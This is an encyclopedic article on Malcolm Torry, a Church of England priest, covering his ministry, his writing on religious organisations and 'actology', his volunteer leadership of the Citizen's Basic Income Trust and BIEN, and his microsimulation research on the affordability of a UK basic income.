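# Malcolm Torry: Anglican priest and basic income researcher

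## Benefits office, priesthood and religious writing

Malcolm Torry (born 1955) is a Church of England priest who has spent about forty years arguing for a basic income in Britain and researching how one might work. He is better known for that work than for his ministry. He directed the charity now called the Citizen's Basic Income Trust from 2001 to 2020, held office in the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international network of researchers and advocates, and wrote or edited many books on the subject. For most of that time he was also a parish priest. His other books are about churches as organisations and, since 2020, about a philosophy of his own that he calls actology.

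A basic income is a regular payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Torry explains in *Basic Income*, an essay for the publisher Palgrave, that the amount may vary with age but with nothing else, including the person's other income. He also calls it a Citizen's Income or Citizen's Basic Income.

A means-tested benefit is a state payment that depends on a household's income or savings and shrinks as the household's other income rises. Britain's main one for people of working age is Universal Credit. According to the government's guide to *Universal Credit*, the payment falls by 55p for every £1 of wages, so someone who earns an extra £10 keeps £4.50. Claimants who are responsible for a child, or who have a disability or health condition that affects their ability to work, can earn a certain sum, the work allowance, before the reduction starts. The allowance is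 £427 a month for those who get help with housing costs and £710 for most others. A parent with housing help who earns £627 a month is £200 over the allowance and so loses £110 of benefit.

Under a basic income, earning the same £10 would not reduce the payment, so the worker would keep all of the £10 except any tax on it. Torry concludes that a basic income "would never be an employment disincentive". This is true of the payment itself, because its withdrawal rate is zero. Whether people would work as much as before also depends on the taxes that fund the scheme and on how many people would use a secure income to cut their hours.

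### From Brixton to the City of London

Torry left university in 1976 and took a job at the Supplementary Benefit office in Brixton, south London, where he first encountered means testing and spent two years dealing with the public. Supplementary Benefit was the main means-tested payment of the time. In *My Basic Income Story*, a short memoir he wrote for BIEN's thirtieth anniversary in 2016, Torry describes such benefits as inefficient, degrading and a discouragement to work, and he has said elsewhere that the experience degraded the staff as well as the claimants. The staff's favourite benefit was Child Benefit, which paid the same amount to every family with the same number of children, whatever the family's circumstances. He and his colleagues could not see why more of the system did not work that way.

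Torry wrote down these memories of a single benefits office decades later, when he was promoting basic income. They explain his motives well enough, but they are weak evidence about means testing in general, and his later case for basic income does not depend on them.

He left Brixton in 1978 to train for ordination, and from 1980 to 2014 he served full-time in four South London parishes, where he writes that he saw "yet more of the damage" that the benefits system could do. In 1982, while he was a priest at Elephant and Castle, the government's social security department invited him to its summer school, somewhat to his surprise. The people there discussed alternatives to the existing benefits system, and basic income came up as a serious one, as he told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen in *Dr. Malcolm Torry on Basic Income* (2025). He had already seen the system's faults while working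 at the Brixton counter, along with Child Benefit as a working example of something better, and the summer school introduced him to basic income as a policy.

Torry's last full-time post was in Greenwich. Author notes from 2013, which accompany his *There are many convincing arguments in favour of a Citizen's Income* and his book of that year, describe him as Team Rector of the parish of East Greenwich and Vicar of Holy Trinity, Greenwich Peninsula. A team rector leads a group of clergy who share the care of one large parish. This parish covered the whole of the Greenwich Peninsula, a stretch of former industrial land in a bend of the Thames, and two other communities, and Torry found it very demanding. He also co-ordinated the peninsula's chaplaincy. The Bishop of Woolwich allowed him half a day a week for his basic income work, according to a tribute from the Citizen's Income Trust, as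 the charity was called for many years.

The trust dates his early retirement to 2013, and Torry dates it to 2014. Torry's date seems more likely. According to the author note in his book *Mediating Institutions* (2016), he spent thirty-four years in full-time ministry, which matches 1980 to 2014, and a book he published in 2014 still describes him as Vicar of Holy Trinity. He says he retired because interest in basic income had suddenly grown and publishers were asking him for books.

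After retiring, Torry returned to part-time church work at St Mary Abchurch, a small church off Cannon Street in the City of London, designed by Christopher Wren and completed in 1686. It is a guild church, one of a group in the City with their own Acts of Parliament. The Charity Commission's register entry for the Guild Church Council of St Mary Abchurch lists him as chair, with an appointment date of 31 August 2022.

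He still serves there, though his title seems to have changed. He signs his Palgrave essay as Priest in Charge, and an older page of A Church Near You, the Church of England's online directory, gives the same title. The directory's current entry, *St Mary Abchurch*, lists him as Chaplain. The building has no regular services for now, while the church prepares for a large conservation project, and its website directs worshippers to a Thursday Communion at St Stephen Walbrook, another City church.

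Torry has several degrees, and the trust's tribute calls collecting them his hobby. The 2013 author notes list first degrees in philosophy, theology and mathematics, another in economics and management, and higher degrees in theology and social policy. Jacobsen's introduction to the 2025 interview also mentions psychology. His most recent degree is a doctorate from the University of Staffordshire, with a thesis on the French philosopher Maurice Blondel. The university's library added the thesis to its repository in July 2026. This must be at least his second doctorate, since the 2013 notes already call him Dr Torry.

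Torry later drew on economics and social policy in his basic income research, much of which he did as a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics. He also drew on management and theology in several books about churches.

### Books on religious organisations

Torry's *The Parish* covers a priest's daily work, from pastoral care and liturgy to youth work and urban regeneration. He conceived it as a reply to a volume by academics that took, in the publisher's phrase, "an ivory-tower view". *Managing God's Business* (2005) is more theoretical. It discusses how to define religious and faith-based organisations, how to study them, and what difference it makes that they operate in a largely secular Western Europe. The publisher describes it as the first systematic book on the subject. *Bridgebuilders* (2010) is a history of workplace chaplaincy.

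Torry sets out his position most fully in *Managing Religion* (2014), whose two volumes cover relationships within religious organisations and their dealings with the world around them, respectively. His argument depends on defining a religious organisation as one whose main purpose is to gather for worship, and he holds that only congregations fit this definition. He classes a Christian homelessness charity or a missionary society as a faith-based organisation because it exists to carry out a particular task.

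Torry thinks two differences between congregations and other organisations limit what a church can borrow from ordinary management theory. First, management theory treats an organisation as an instrument and judges it by results such as output, efficiency or growth. A food bank can count the parcels it hands out, but a congregation fulfils its purpose by meeting and worshipping, and has no further product to count. Second, authority in a company runs through the board and managers, while the highest authority in a congregation is the will of God as its members understand it. A member who dislikes the vicar's plan can therefore always appeal to an authority outside the organisation.

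According to the chapter summaries of *Managing Religion*, each chapter of the first volume after the two introductory ones takes some New Testament texts, looks at how congregations handle the same matter today, brings in secular theory, and asks what connects the three. Torry finds little about managing volunteers that congregations could use, because nearly everyone who does the work is also a member, and members do not expect to be managed and may well resent it. He thinks companies might learn about organisational culture from churches, which have long experience of holding people together with a shared story. He finds both parallels and differences between clergy and private-sector managers, and closes with a case study of clergy teams, having led one himself in East Greenwich.

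The definition is much narrower than ordinary usage, which would count a diocese or a mission agency as religious. It is useful because it separates bodies that one can sensibly assess by results from bodies that one cannot. The claim that congregations have no main aim needs qualifying, since congregations plan, raise money for the roof and try to attract new members, and Torry gives strategy a chapter. He can defend the weaker claim that these aims are secondary, and that a congregation which missed all of them would still be a congregation. His cases are all Christian and British, and the argument might need changes to fit American churches, which have a different relationship with the state.

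*Mediating Institutions* looks beyond the congregation to the bodies and informal arrangements that connect religious institutions with workplaces, housing estates and society at large. One example is workplace chaplaincy, which Torry knew from experience. Much of the material comes from the Thames Gateway, the redevelopment area along the river east of London, with further case studies from south-east London, Europe and the United States. Torry argues that good relationships between religious institutions and other groups are essential for a cohesive and peaceful society. Case studies like these can show how such relationships start and what sustains them, but showing that they are essential would require a comparison with places that lack them.

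### Actology

In 2020, the year he stopped directing the trust, Torry published *Actology*, the first in a series of philosophical books. He coined the title to contrast with "ontology", the study of being. Actology is the view that reality is action in changing patterns rather than beings that change.

The Greek philosopher Heraclitus's old example of a river illustrates the contrast. People usually think of a river as a thing that undergoes changes, such as rising, flooding or shifting its bed. For Torry, the flowing comes first, and "the river" is our name for a pattern in the flowing that lasts for a while and also changes. He wants to think of human beings, the universe and God in the same way.

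He presents the idea as the recovery of a neglected tradition, one of two streams he sees in Western philosophy. The larger stream favours being, unity and permanence, and he traces it to Parmenides, who denied that real change was possible, and to Plato. The smaller, neglected one favours action, diversity and change, and begins with Heraclitus. *Actology* follows it through Plato (whom he places in both streams), Aristotle and Hegel to modern thinkers. These include Blondel, Henri Bergson, who wrote on time as lived duration, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the process philosophers, for whom events are more basic than things, and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Geoffrey Studdert Kennedy, a chaplain and poet of the First World War, and the Cambridge theologian John Boys Smith are also included, though few histories of philosophy would mention these two Anglican clergymen.

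Torry's interest predates the series. The theological bibliography IxTheo, under *Torry, Malcolm 1955-*, lists his article "'Logic' and 'action': two new readings of the New Testament" between his management books of 2005 and 2016.

Seven more volumes have followed. *Actological Readings in Continental Philosophy* (2023) examines how the philosophies of eleven European thinkers, from Immanuel Kant and Friedrich Nietzsche to Michel Foucault and Michel Serres, look if reality is action, and what each can add to an actology. *An Actology of the Given* (2023) is about gifts and giving. It is the closest to his other career because it covers social policy as well as anthropology and biblical texts. His Christian case for basic income also rests on the idea of a gift without conditions. He then published a reading of Mark's Gospel, followed by *An Actological Metaphysic* (2023), on truth, causality,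 time and space, and *An Actological Theology* (2024). *A Multidisciplinary Actology* (July 2025) applies the method to mathematics, the natural and social sciences, ethics, politics and organisational behaviour.

The eighth book, *An Actological Dogmatics* (May 2026), works through the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of faith that many churches still recite. The Creed is probably the hardest test he could have chosen, because it says that Christ is "of one Being with the Father", and the Greek term behind that phrase belongs to the vocabulary of being that actology is meant to replace. Readers who accept the Creed's authority will want to know whether restating it in terms of action changes the doctrine.

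Torry also shares a general difficulty with the process philosophers. Actions seem to need something that acts, as walking needs a walker. The standard reply is that the walker is also a pattern of activity, only a slower and more stable one. That reply is coherent, but the actologist must still explain what makes a pattern the same pattern from one day to the next, and a philosopher of being will suspect that the answer reintroduces beings under another name. The publisher's description of *Actology* recommends the approach as "far more in tune" with a diverse and rapidly changing world, which might make it attractive but is no reason to think it true.

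In his Staffordshire thesis, *The concept of action in Maurice Blondel's philosophy* (2026), Torry asks what the word "action" means in Blondel's *L'Action* of 1893, the 1936 version, and the writings around them. He sorts passages into three groups: those where the word already means action in general, those that one could easily rewrite to give it that meaning, and those where one could stretch its meaning that far. He finds that "action" means human action in 1893 and broadens to action in general only in later writings. Torry concludes that Blondel could have used the broad sense throughout but had reasons not to. Over the same years, Blondel moved from philosophy with implications for theology to theology that he treated philosophically, and Torry connects the two shifts. One can therefore regard the later Blondel with some confidence as a forerunner of actology, a philosophy in which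 everything is action, but the case is weaker for the 1893 book, which on Torry's reading is about human action.

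## Running the Citizen's Basic Income Trust and serving BIEN

In 1982, the year Torry attended the government's summer school, the Conservative MP Brandon Rhys Williams put a scheme for unconditional incomes, which his research assistant Hermione Parker had helped him develop, to a parliamentary committee. Little came of the proposal in Parliament, but Torry (2020), in *The Role of Research in the Basic Income Debate in the UK*, writes that the interest it aroused led to the founding of the Basic Income Research Group in 1984. The founders met at the London offices of the National Council for Voluntary Organisations, which sponsored the group until it became independent in 1987.

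Torry counts himself among the founders, telling Jacobsen that by 1984–85 "a group of us had founded" the organisation. In its farewell tribute, the Citizen's Income Trust dated his joining to 1985, by which time the group had already published its first two bulletins. Torry describes the founding meeting in his 2016 memoir but does not say he was there. The trust's date is more specific and probably right, though anyone who joined a small volunteer group that early could reasonably feel like a founder.

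He was the group's secretary from 1987 to 1993. It registered as a charity in May 1989 and changed its name to the Citizen's Income Trust in 1992. According to the tribute, a generous benefactor required the new name, hoping to benefit from a lively public debate about citizenship that "has long since subsided". The Citizen's Basic Income Trust's general introduction to its work doesn't mention the benefactor. It explains the name by saying that social security reform is part of the wider debate about citizenship, which was probably the benefactor's reasoning.

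The benefactor's money paid for three part-time directors in succession. Richard Clements, director from 1993 to 1996, had edited the left-wing paper Tribune and run the office of the Labour leader Neil Kinnock. The Citizen's Income Newsletter later described him as particularly good at getting basic income into the press.

### Volunteer director, 2001 to 2020

In 2001 the funder did not renew the grant, the director resigned and the chair, Evelyn McEwen, died. The trustees chose to carry on with volunteers and small donations rather than close the trust or look for new money. Torry offered to be director without pay, and Annie Miller, a trustee since the founding, became chair. Until he retired from his parish, Torry had only his weekly half-day for the job.

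Much of the work was clerical. Torry prepared agendas, drafted minutes and annual reports, and did the accounts until a treasurer took over. He set up the website, learning the computing skills as he went. He also edited the Trust's *Citizen's Income Newsletter* from the second issue of 2001 to the second issue of 2020. Its list of contents shows about sixty issues in that time, usually three a year, but four a year from 2017 to 2019. A typical issue had an editorial on government policy, news, a main article and several book reviews. Torry wrote many of the reviews, and he wrote the article too when he could not persuade anyone else to. Contributors covered Iran's cash payments, the pilot projects in Namibia and India, and what Scottish independence might mean for benefits. One editorial in 2018 was about the future of employment.

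The trust describes itself as an educational body that promotes debate about basic income but does not campaign for it. In 2004 its trustees decided that "the public" was too large an audience for them, so they would try to educate current and future opinion-formers instead. They began with a survey of MPs.

The Citizen's Income Trust sent a questionnaire to every MP, with encouragement from the Labour MP Lynne Jones and from Archy Kirkwood, who chaired the Commons work and pensions committee. It published the results in its last newsletter of 2004. Of the 659 MPs, 71 returned the questionnaire and 11 sent letters, so about one in eight replied. Asked whether a Citizen's Income might be a useful basis for reform, 41 said yes and 11 said no. Forty-six supported a Royal Commission on income maintenance, a formal public inquiry into the benefits system, and 16 opposed it.

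In 2007 the trust put the same questions, including one about a Citizen's Income, to the House of Lords and received 134 replies.

| Group | MPs: yes | MPs: no | Peers: yes | Peers: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Labour | 16 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 16 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Crossbench (no party) | – | – | 26 | 3 |
| Bishops | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
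| Total | 41 | 11 | 73 | 14 |

The newsletter's announcement that both Houses "support a Citizen's Income approach" went well beyond these figures. The 41 MPs who said yes were about 6% of the Commons, and members who already wanted to reform benefits were probably the most likely to reply. Liberal Democrats held about one seat in twelve but sent roughly a quarter of the MPs' replies. The question was also easy to agree with, since an MP could think that basic income "might" be a useful starting point without wanting to introduce it.

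Every party had supporters in the survey, but the table does not support Torry's statement to Jacobsen that opinions did not correlate strongly with party. Across both Houses, Labour and Liberal Democrat members said yes by 64 to 8, while Conservatives said no by 14 to 13. The survey's most useful result for the trust was probably a list of sympathetic politicians, as 48 MPs said they would like to help bring about all-party agreement on reform.

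On 6 June 2014, the trust held a conference at the British Library. Its conference report (Citizen's Income Trust, 2014) puts the attendance at 63. Torry opened by advising people to avoid the words "minimum" and "guarantee", because in Britain both suggest means testing. Among the later speakers, John McDonnell, a Labour MP, wanted the trust to use polling to learn how to sell the idea, and to build alliances that would make basic income safe for party leaders to support. Natalie Bennett, who led the Green Party, called the trust both a think tank and a campaign, and said that the campaign needed something clear for people to sign up to. Bert Schouwenburg, speaking about trade unions, wanted the trust to reach seven million union members, starting with the branches.

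Chris Goulden raised a harder problem, drawing on the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's work on poverty. Means-tested benefits pay a couple less than twice the single person's rate, because people who share a home also share its costs. A basic income would pay each of them the full individual amount. If the scheme had to be revenue neutral, with roughly no net cost to the government, people living alone would lose out relative to couples.

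The trust could do little of what the speakers asked. According to the Charity Commission's *Citizen's Income Trust* entry, its income was £4,300 in 2014, and its highest between 2012 and 2016 was £7,410. In a funding appeal a few years later, the Citizen's Basic Income Trust reported that printing its introductory booklet had cost £1,025 and a student poster £580, and that it expected to overspend by about £2,000 that year. On this budget it could not commission regular national polls or send speakers to union branches around the country. It had no paid press officer, and when politicians quoted its research selectively in 2016, the trustees decided to stop publishing results on schemes that would not work.

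Torry organised a new constitution in 2017, and the trust became a Charitable Incorporated Organisation, a legal form that allows a charity to hold property and sign contracts in its own name. It registered on 8 February as the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, and the Charity Commission removed the old charity from the register the following January. The old trust deed referred to schemes that "guarantee" everyone an unconditional right to an independent income. In the new constitution, the trustees replaced this with the standard definition of a basic income, which is more exact and avoids "guarantee", one of the two words that Torry had warned the conference about.

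The trust's largest event took place at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 20 February 2018. The trust had help with the cost and organisation, and LSE's *Citizen's Basic Income Day* (2018) names several of the school's departments and the United Nations Development Programme among the hosts. About 150 people attended during the day and 400 in the evening. The morning covered definitions, politics and costing methods. In the afternoon, people involved in pilot projects and experiments compared their experience. Those from Scotland, Serbia and the Netherlands had all met the same obstacle, because a genuine local pilot has to change participants' taxes and benefits and only central government can do that.

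In the evening the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the economist John Kay debated whether William Beveridge would have recommended a basic income if he had been writing his report today. Beveridge's 1942 report was the blueprint for Britain's post-war social security system, and the LSE was marking the report's 75th anniversary. The audience voted for the motion by 58% to 42%. That margin is modest for an event about basic income, which suggests that not everyone who attended already supported the idea.

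Later in 2018 the trust published a draft Act of Parliament. It lists the drafters as a solicitor, a tax accountant, a student of the philosophy of law, and Torry, who drew on his time in the benefits office. They modelled the draft on the legislation that had introduced Universal Credit and called the payment a Fair Allowance. Anyone in Great Britain aged 16 or over would receive it unless Child Benefit was still being paid for them, as it would be for a 17-year-old at school whose parents claimed it. Officials could not reduce the payment because of other income or require anyone to look for work in return.

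The trust offered the draft as an educational exercise and invited readers to suggest amendments, so BIEN's news report was too generous in calling it the first tangible step towards a basic income policy in Britain. The report also noted that the draft had rules for pilot schemes but no costs. The draft does show that the rules for entitlement could be simple, but it leaves out the difficult decisions about how much to pay and which taxes to raise.

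### The trust after Torry

Torry stepped down in 2020. The tribute does not name a new director, and the work seems to have passed to the trustees. Annie Miller was chair until February 2023, with Mark Wadsworth as secretary and treasurer. Simon Duffy then held all three offices at once, as the Citizen's Basic Income Trust's *Annual report and accounts for the year ending 31 December 2023* (2024) records.

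Spending almost stopped. It had been £5,730 in 2015, but the Charity Commission's *Financial history Basic Income Research Group* gives £514 for 2021 and £81 for 2022. In 2023 and 2024 the trust's only spending was on bank and PayPal charges, about £65 a year. This fall suggests that much of the trust's activity had depended on one person, although volunteers can do a good deal without spending money and the pandemic had stopped most public events.

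The trustees agreed a transition plan in 2023, and most of the board changed the following year. Matthew Johnson became chair, Elliott Johnson became secretary, and Howard Reed, an economist who has modelled basic income schemes, became treasurer. According to the Basic Income Research Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ending 31 December 2024* (2025), the new board wanted to return to the charity's roots. On 21 February 2025 the charity formally took back its original name, the Basic Income Research Group.

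The Basic Income Research Group now pays other people to do research. Its *Annual report and accounts for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) shows £31,500 spent on this in one year, several times the trust's former total annual spending. The money came from reserves and larger donations, and £6,026 was left at the end of the year. The first report, published in December 2025, is about how trade unions see basic income in relation to the move to net zero. Others, on subjects including health, rural economies and pilot schemes, were due in 2026. The group still leaves campaigning to others. Its partner Citizen Network expects it to make the case for basic income while bodies such as UBI Lab Network lead the campaigns. Annie Miller, the last link with the group's founding, announced that she would leave the board when her term ended in February 2026.

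### Posts in BIEN

The trust also helped to found BIEN, which began at a conference in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium, in 1986. The initials stood for Basic Income European Network until 2004, when members voted to replace "European" with "Earth". The trust organised BIEN's 1994 congress in London, which Torry recalls as rather smaller than today's congresses. He had given up the secretaryship the year before, and Clements was director by then.

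His own posts in BIEN came after he retired from full-time ministry. A BIEN news item from October 2016 calls him its co-secretary, and that year he began five years as its General Manager, also unpaid. He thought BIEN could do work that no other body could, including protecting the vocabulary of the debate and spreading accurate information about research and pilots.

BIEN's *Executive Committee* page credits Torry with helping to bring about the "stabilisation" of its registration, administration and finances. The phrase is vague, but the charity register clarifies the part about registration. BIEN is a registered charity in England and Wales. Its number, 1177066, is later in the sequence than the one the trust received in February 2017, so BIEN must have registered while Torry was General Manager. Registration requires this international network, whose committee is scattered, to report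 its trustees and accounts to a single national regulator.

Torry's administrative work for BIEN included the 2020 committee election. The coronavirus pandemic forced BIEN to cancel its congress and with it the General Assembly, where members elect the committee. The Charity Commission allowed charities to cancel such meetings for that year only. The committee arranged an email ballot instead. Candidates sent their statements to the secretary and Torry by 23 August, and members had until 23 September to vote.

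BIEN's rules also required the people who looked after its bank account to be permanent residents of Britain. In 2020 the two were Annie Miller and Jake Eliot, both trustees of the Citizen's Basic Income Trust. A few British volunteers therefore did much of the paperwork for both the worldwide network and the Trust.

Members elected Torry treasurer in August 2021. The treasurer keeps BIEN's accounts, makes payments the committee has agreed, deals with the auditor and proposes financial rules. BIEN does not seem to have appointed another General Manager. Its later list of posts does not include one, and it lists meeting the Charity Commission's requirements as the secretary's responsibility.

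According to the dates in Jacobsen's introduction, Torry left in 2024. An earlier version of the Charity Commission's *Trustees Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN)* page lists him as a trustee from 21 August 2021. A later Charity Commission list omits him and includes two new trustees appointed on 31 August 2024, so he probably left around then.

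## The LSE fellowship and research on affordability

Torry did most of his research on costs while attached to the London School of Economics. He was an honorary Visiting Research Fellow there from May 2011 to April 2012, and then a Visiting Senior Fellow in social policy, appointed for three-year terms. He was in his second term in 2016 and held the post until June 2020. By April 2022 he was a Visiting Fellow at the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research.

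Posts like these are unpaid. A visiting fellow usually gets an academic affiliation, library access and contact with specialists, and in return does research and perhaps gives the occasional seminar. Torry's main research tool was EUROMOD, a University of Essex program that calculates how tax and benefit changes affect individual households. Essex staff trained him to use it. He had started using its predecessor in 2003, when the Essex researcher Holly Sutherland introduced him to it.

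Torry wanted to know whether Britain could pay for a basic income without making poor households poorer. Avoiding losses for those households turned out to be harder than funding the scheme.

### From national accounts to EUROMOD

Researchers originally had two ways of costing a scheme. In the national accounts method, they multiply each payment by the number of people who would get it, then subtract the cost of the benefits the scheme abolishes and the extra tax it raises. For example, paying forty million adults £70 a week would cost about £146 billion a year before any savings. This method gives a total but doesn't show who gains or loses, and it fails when a scheme keeps means-tested benefits, because each household's benefit then shrinks by a different amount.

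In the typical household method, the researcher specifies a household, say a couple with two children, one wage and a certain rent, and calculates its income before and after the reform. Hermione Parker did this for the 1982 scheme. The results are exact for the chosen households, but they don't show how many others would lose income or what the scheme would cost.

Microsimulation, which the economist Tony Atkinson pioneered, can estimate both a scheme's net cost and the losses it would cause for poor households. Torry (2019) describes his procedure in *Static microsimulation research on Citizen’s Basic Income for the UK*. He uses EUROMOD, a program that contains the UK's tax and benefit rules, with data from the Family Resources Survey, a sample of about one in every thousand people. He runs the program once with the current rules and once with a basic income and its accompanying tax changes,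 which gives him two disposable incomes for every household in the sample. He multiplies each household's gain or loss by the number of real households it represents, and adds up the results to get the scheme's net cost. He also counts the households in the poorest fifth that lose more than 5%, 10% or 15% of their income. If the result is unsatisfactory, he changes one payment or tax rate and starts again, a process he calls tedious.

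In 2006 the trust sent a parliamentary inquiry a scheme that would have abolished most means-tested benefits, costed from the national accounts. When Torry simulated a very similar scheme in 2012, he found that about 18% of the households in the sample would lose more than 5% of their income. A student volunteer, Chris Stapenhurst, spent the summer of 2013 varying the details but could not get rid of the losses.

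For a family without work, the basic income roughly replaces the benefits that the scheme abolishes. A low-paid working family loses its in-work benefits too, but it also loses its tax-free allowance and pays a higher tax rate on its wages, and the same basic income cannot cover all these losses. After 2014 Torry stopped looking for schemes that abolished means-tested benefits. His later schemes kept those benefits and counted the basic income as part of a household's means, so that claims would shrink and some would end.

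### The tests of feasibility

From 2015 Torry set his conditions first and then searched for a scheme that met them. In his 2020 article Torry lists these tests, along with a general preference for changing the existing system as little as possible:

- The net cost or saving is no more than £2 billion a year, and the money comes only from income tax, National Insurance (the payroll contribution that funds the state pension and some other benefits) and existing benefits.
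- Income tax rates rise by no more than three percentage points.
- Inequality falls, and so does poverty on every measure.
- Fewer households receive means-tested benefits.
- Fewer than 2% of low-income households lose more than 5% of their disposable income.

The limits on funding and tax rates owe a lot to Donald Hirsch, whom Torry calls a "friendly critic". Hirsch wrote a paper on basic income for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation in 2015 and doubted that voters would accept large tax rises. Torry accepts this point even though a higher rate may do no harm to people who get the money back as a basic income, because he thinks people react to the tax rate itself and not only to what they have left.

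Torry excludes carbon taxes and other new sources of revenue partly because a government could spend the proceeds on something else. If it abolished the tax-free allowance instead, it would have to return the money at once or leave households across the income range worse off. New taxes would also change household incomes in ways his simulation does not cover.

Most of the money in his schemes comes from that allowance. In 2018–19 people paid no income tax on their first £11,850, which saved a basic-rate taxpayer £2,370 a year. The equivalent threshold for National Insurance saved another £1,011. Together these come to £65 a week, so a basic income of that size is largely a tax allowance paid in cash. People who earn too little to use the allowance also receive it.

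The three-point limit applies only to income tax, so overall tax rates can rise by more. Torry's scheme also charges National Insurance at 12% on all earnings, whereas high earners had paid 2% on the top slice. For a higher-rate taxpayer, the combined rate on an extra pound of wages would rise from 42% to 55%. A part-time worker who had paid nothing on the first pound of wages would pay 35%. If Hirsch is right about how voters react to tax rates, they might well notice these changes more than the three-point rise in income tax.

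### The £70 result

In the 2020 article, Torry estimates that a scheme meeting these tests could pay a working-age adult at most £70 a week, with small increases in Child Benefit. A couple would receive £140 a week, or about £607 a month, which he rounds to £600.

That sum is a secure income, but few couples would be £607 better off. Under the 2018–19 tax rules, if both partners in a couple with no children and no means-tested benefits earned £25,000, each would pay about £79 a week more in tax and National Insurance and receive £70, so together they would lose about £19 a week. If only one of them worked, they would gain about £60 a week, leaving aside smaller allowances. A couple on means-tested benefits would have those benefits reduced when they received the basic income, so their gain would be mostly in security.

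The 2019 paper gives the detailed results for this scheme and two alternatives. *Two feasible Basic Income schemes for the UK* (Torry, 2022) adds two more schemes, using UKMOD, the British version of EUROMOD. In the table, the first four schemes raise the basic rate of income tax from 20% to 23%, and the last keeps it at 20%.

| Scheme (weekly payment at age 25–64) | Tax-free allowance | Rise in weekly Child Benefit | Net cost per year | Low-income households losing over 5% | Fall in child poverty |
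|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, £65 | None | £20 | £1.41bn | 3.71% | 42% |
| 2019, £70 | None | £5 | £1.14bn | 4.19% | 25% |
| 2019, £50 | £4,000 | £10 | £0.21bn | 0.73% | 28% |
| 2022, £65 | £3,000 | £10 | £1.1bn | 1.94% | 30% |
| 2022, £65, simplest version | None | None | £3.67bn | 6.44% | 13% |

The £70 scheme fails the last of the tests that Torry lists in the 2020 article, since 4.19% is more than twice the limit. He had conceded in 2019 that he had not applied this test rigorously and that only the £50 scheme met it. £70 may not be the maximum. Torry tried it because someone had asked him whether it was possible, and the 2019 paper reports no trial of a higher figure. The extra £5 for adults also leaves much less for Child Benefit, so the scheme does less for poor children.

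During the pandemic, in *Evaluation of a Recovery Basic Income*, Torry modelled a temporary basic income meant to prevent a recession as the virus subsided, followed by a permanent revenue-neutral one.

The first 2022 scheme passes the 2% test, though Torry had adjusted some of the rules by then. He allowed the top rate of income tax to rise by four points, and he counted only half of each basic income when recalculating help with rent and council tax. To identify low-income households, he ranked households by disposable income, adjusted for household size, whereas in 2019 he had ranked them by income before taxes and benefits. The new measure is probably a better guide to who is poor, but it makes the fall from 3.71% to 1.94% not a like-for-like improvement.

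This scheme would hardly reduce means testing. The share of households on any means-tested benefit would fall from 30.90% to 30.49%, a drop of about one household in 250. Torry prefers to point to the size of claims, which would change more. The share of households receiving more than £200 a month would fall from 24.1% to 21.4%. The case for the scheme therefore rests mainly on lower poverty and a more secure income, and would disappoint those who support basic income as a way to end means tests.

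### Other modellers and the limits of the model

Luke Martinelli, at the Bath institute that Torry later joined, and Howard Reed, now the trust's treasurer, modelled a range of schemes and reached more pessimistic conclusions. According to Torry, their schemes tended either to cause large losses for poor households or to need money from outside the tax and benefits system. Martinelli describes a "trilemma" in which a scheme cannot be affordable and adequate and still deliver the advantages its supporters promise.

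Torry replies that they asked a different question. They evaluated a variety of schemes and discussed the results, whereas he asked whether any scheme could meet a fixed list of conditions, which one example is enough to show. His logic is sound, but his list has no test of adequacy, the part of the trilemma that a payment of £65 or £70 most obviously fails. He accepts that nobody could live on that amount, and told Jacobsen that a basic income would never be enough to live on entirely.

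The disagreement has also narrowed. In a 2019 report for the think tank Compass, Reed and Stewart Lansley proposed £60 a week, with funding much like Torry's. Torry welcomed the proposal as a sign of consensus. Researchers who drop his cost limit reach very different results. In *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, Widerquist and Arndt (2023) considered a basic income close to the poverty level, with £8,040 a year for each adult, about £155 a week, and half that for each child. They estimated its net cost at £45 billion, or 2% of GDP. Torry's rules would exclude this scheme because it costs more than twenty times his limit. Whether 2% of GDP is too much to spend on such an income is a political question.

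Torry himself raises the further objection that EUROMOD is static. It calculates household incomes immediately after a reform, assuming that everyone keeps working as before. If many people then cut their hours, tax revenue would fall and the scheme would no longer pay for itself.

As a partial answer, Torry has calculated how much of any extra earnings people would keep. In one version, he adds £200 a month to everyone's wages in the model and measures the change in disposable income. Someone whose disposable income rises by only £70 has in effect paid 65% tax on the extra wages. Under his 2018 scheme, fewer people without jobs would have faced very high rates on starting work, but many of the lowest-paid workers would have moved up to the rates that better-paid workers faced. He admits that it is unclear how closely people's behaviour follows these incentives.

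Newer models partly fill the gap. In *Short-term impacts of Universal Basic Income on population mental health inequalities*, Thomson et al. (2024) used SimPaths to follow a simulated population of 25,000 from 2022 to 2026, including moves in and out of work. They studied mental health, but a similar model could also test whether Torry's schemes would remain revenue neutral after the first day.

### Two hearings in Parliament

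On 14 September 2016 the Scottish National Party MP Ronnie Cowan opened a debate on basic income in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects outside the government's programme. He quoted Torry approvingly. The Conservative MP Julian Knight then mentioned a report by Torry in which the basic rate of income tax would have to rise to 48p in the pound, and asked how that was "supportable in a modern economy". Cowan replied only that nobody had yet worked out a complete solution.

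The figure was genuine, but it came from a scheme that Torry had rejected. His 2015 working paper tested three schemes. Scheme C, which someone had asked him to include, would have paid working-age adults £160 a week, based on the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's estimates of the minimum needed for an acceptable standard of living. It would have required a 28-percentage-point rise in income tax, and 29% of the poorest tenth of households would still have lost more than a tenth of their income. Scheme B would have paid £50 a week, required a three-point rise and cut child poverty by a quarter. Torry judged B feasible, although 4.37% of low-income households would have lost more than 5% of their income. Cowan could not point any of this out because he did not have the paper with him.

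Later in the debate the employment minister, Damian Hinds, said that a basic income would create too many losers among the poorest families and greatly increase child poverty, "a point confirmed through modelling even by the Citizen's Income Trust". Torry objects that this was again true only of schemes the paper had rejected. His complaint is fair, but his article cuts the quotation short. In the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th September 2016* (2016), Hinds first attributes the finding to a report by Compass and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, then cites the trust as further support.

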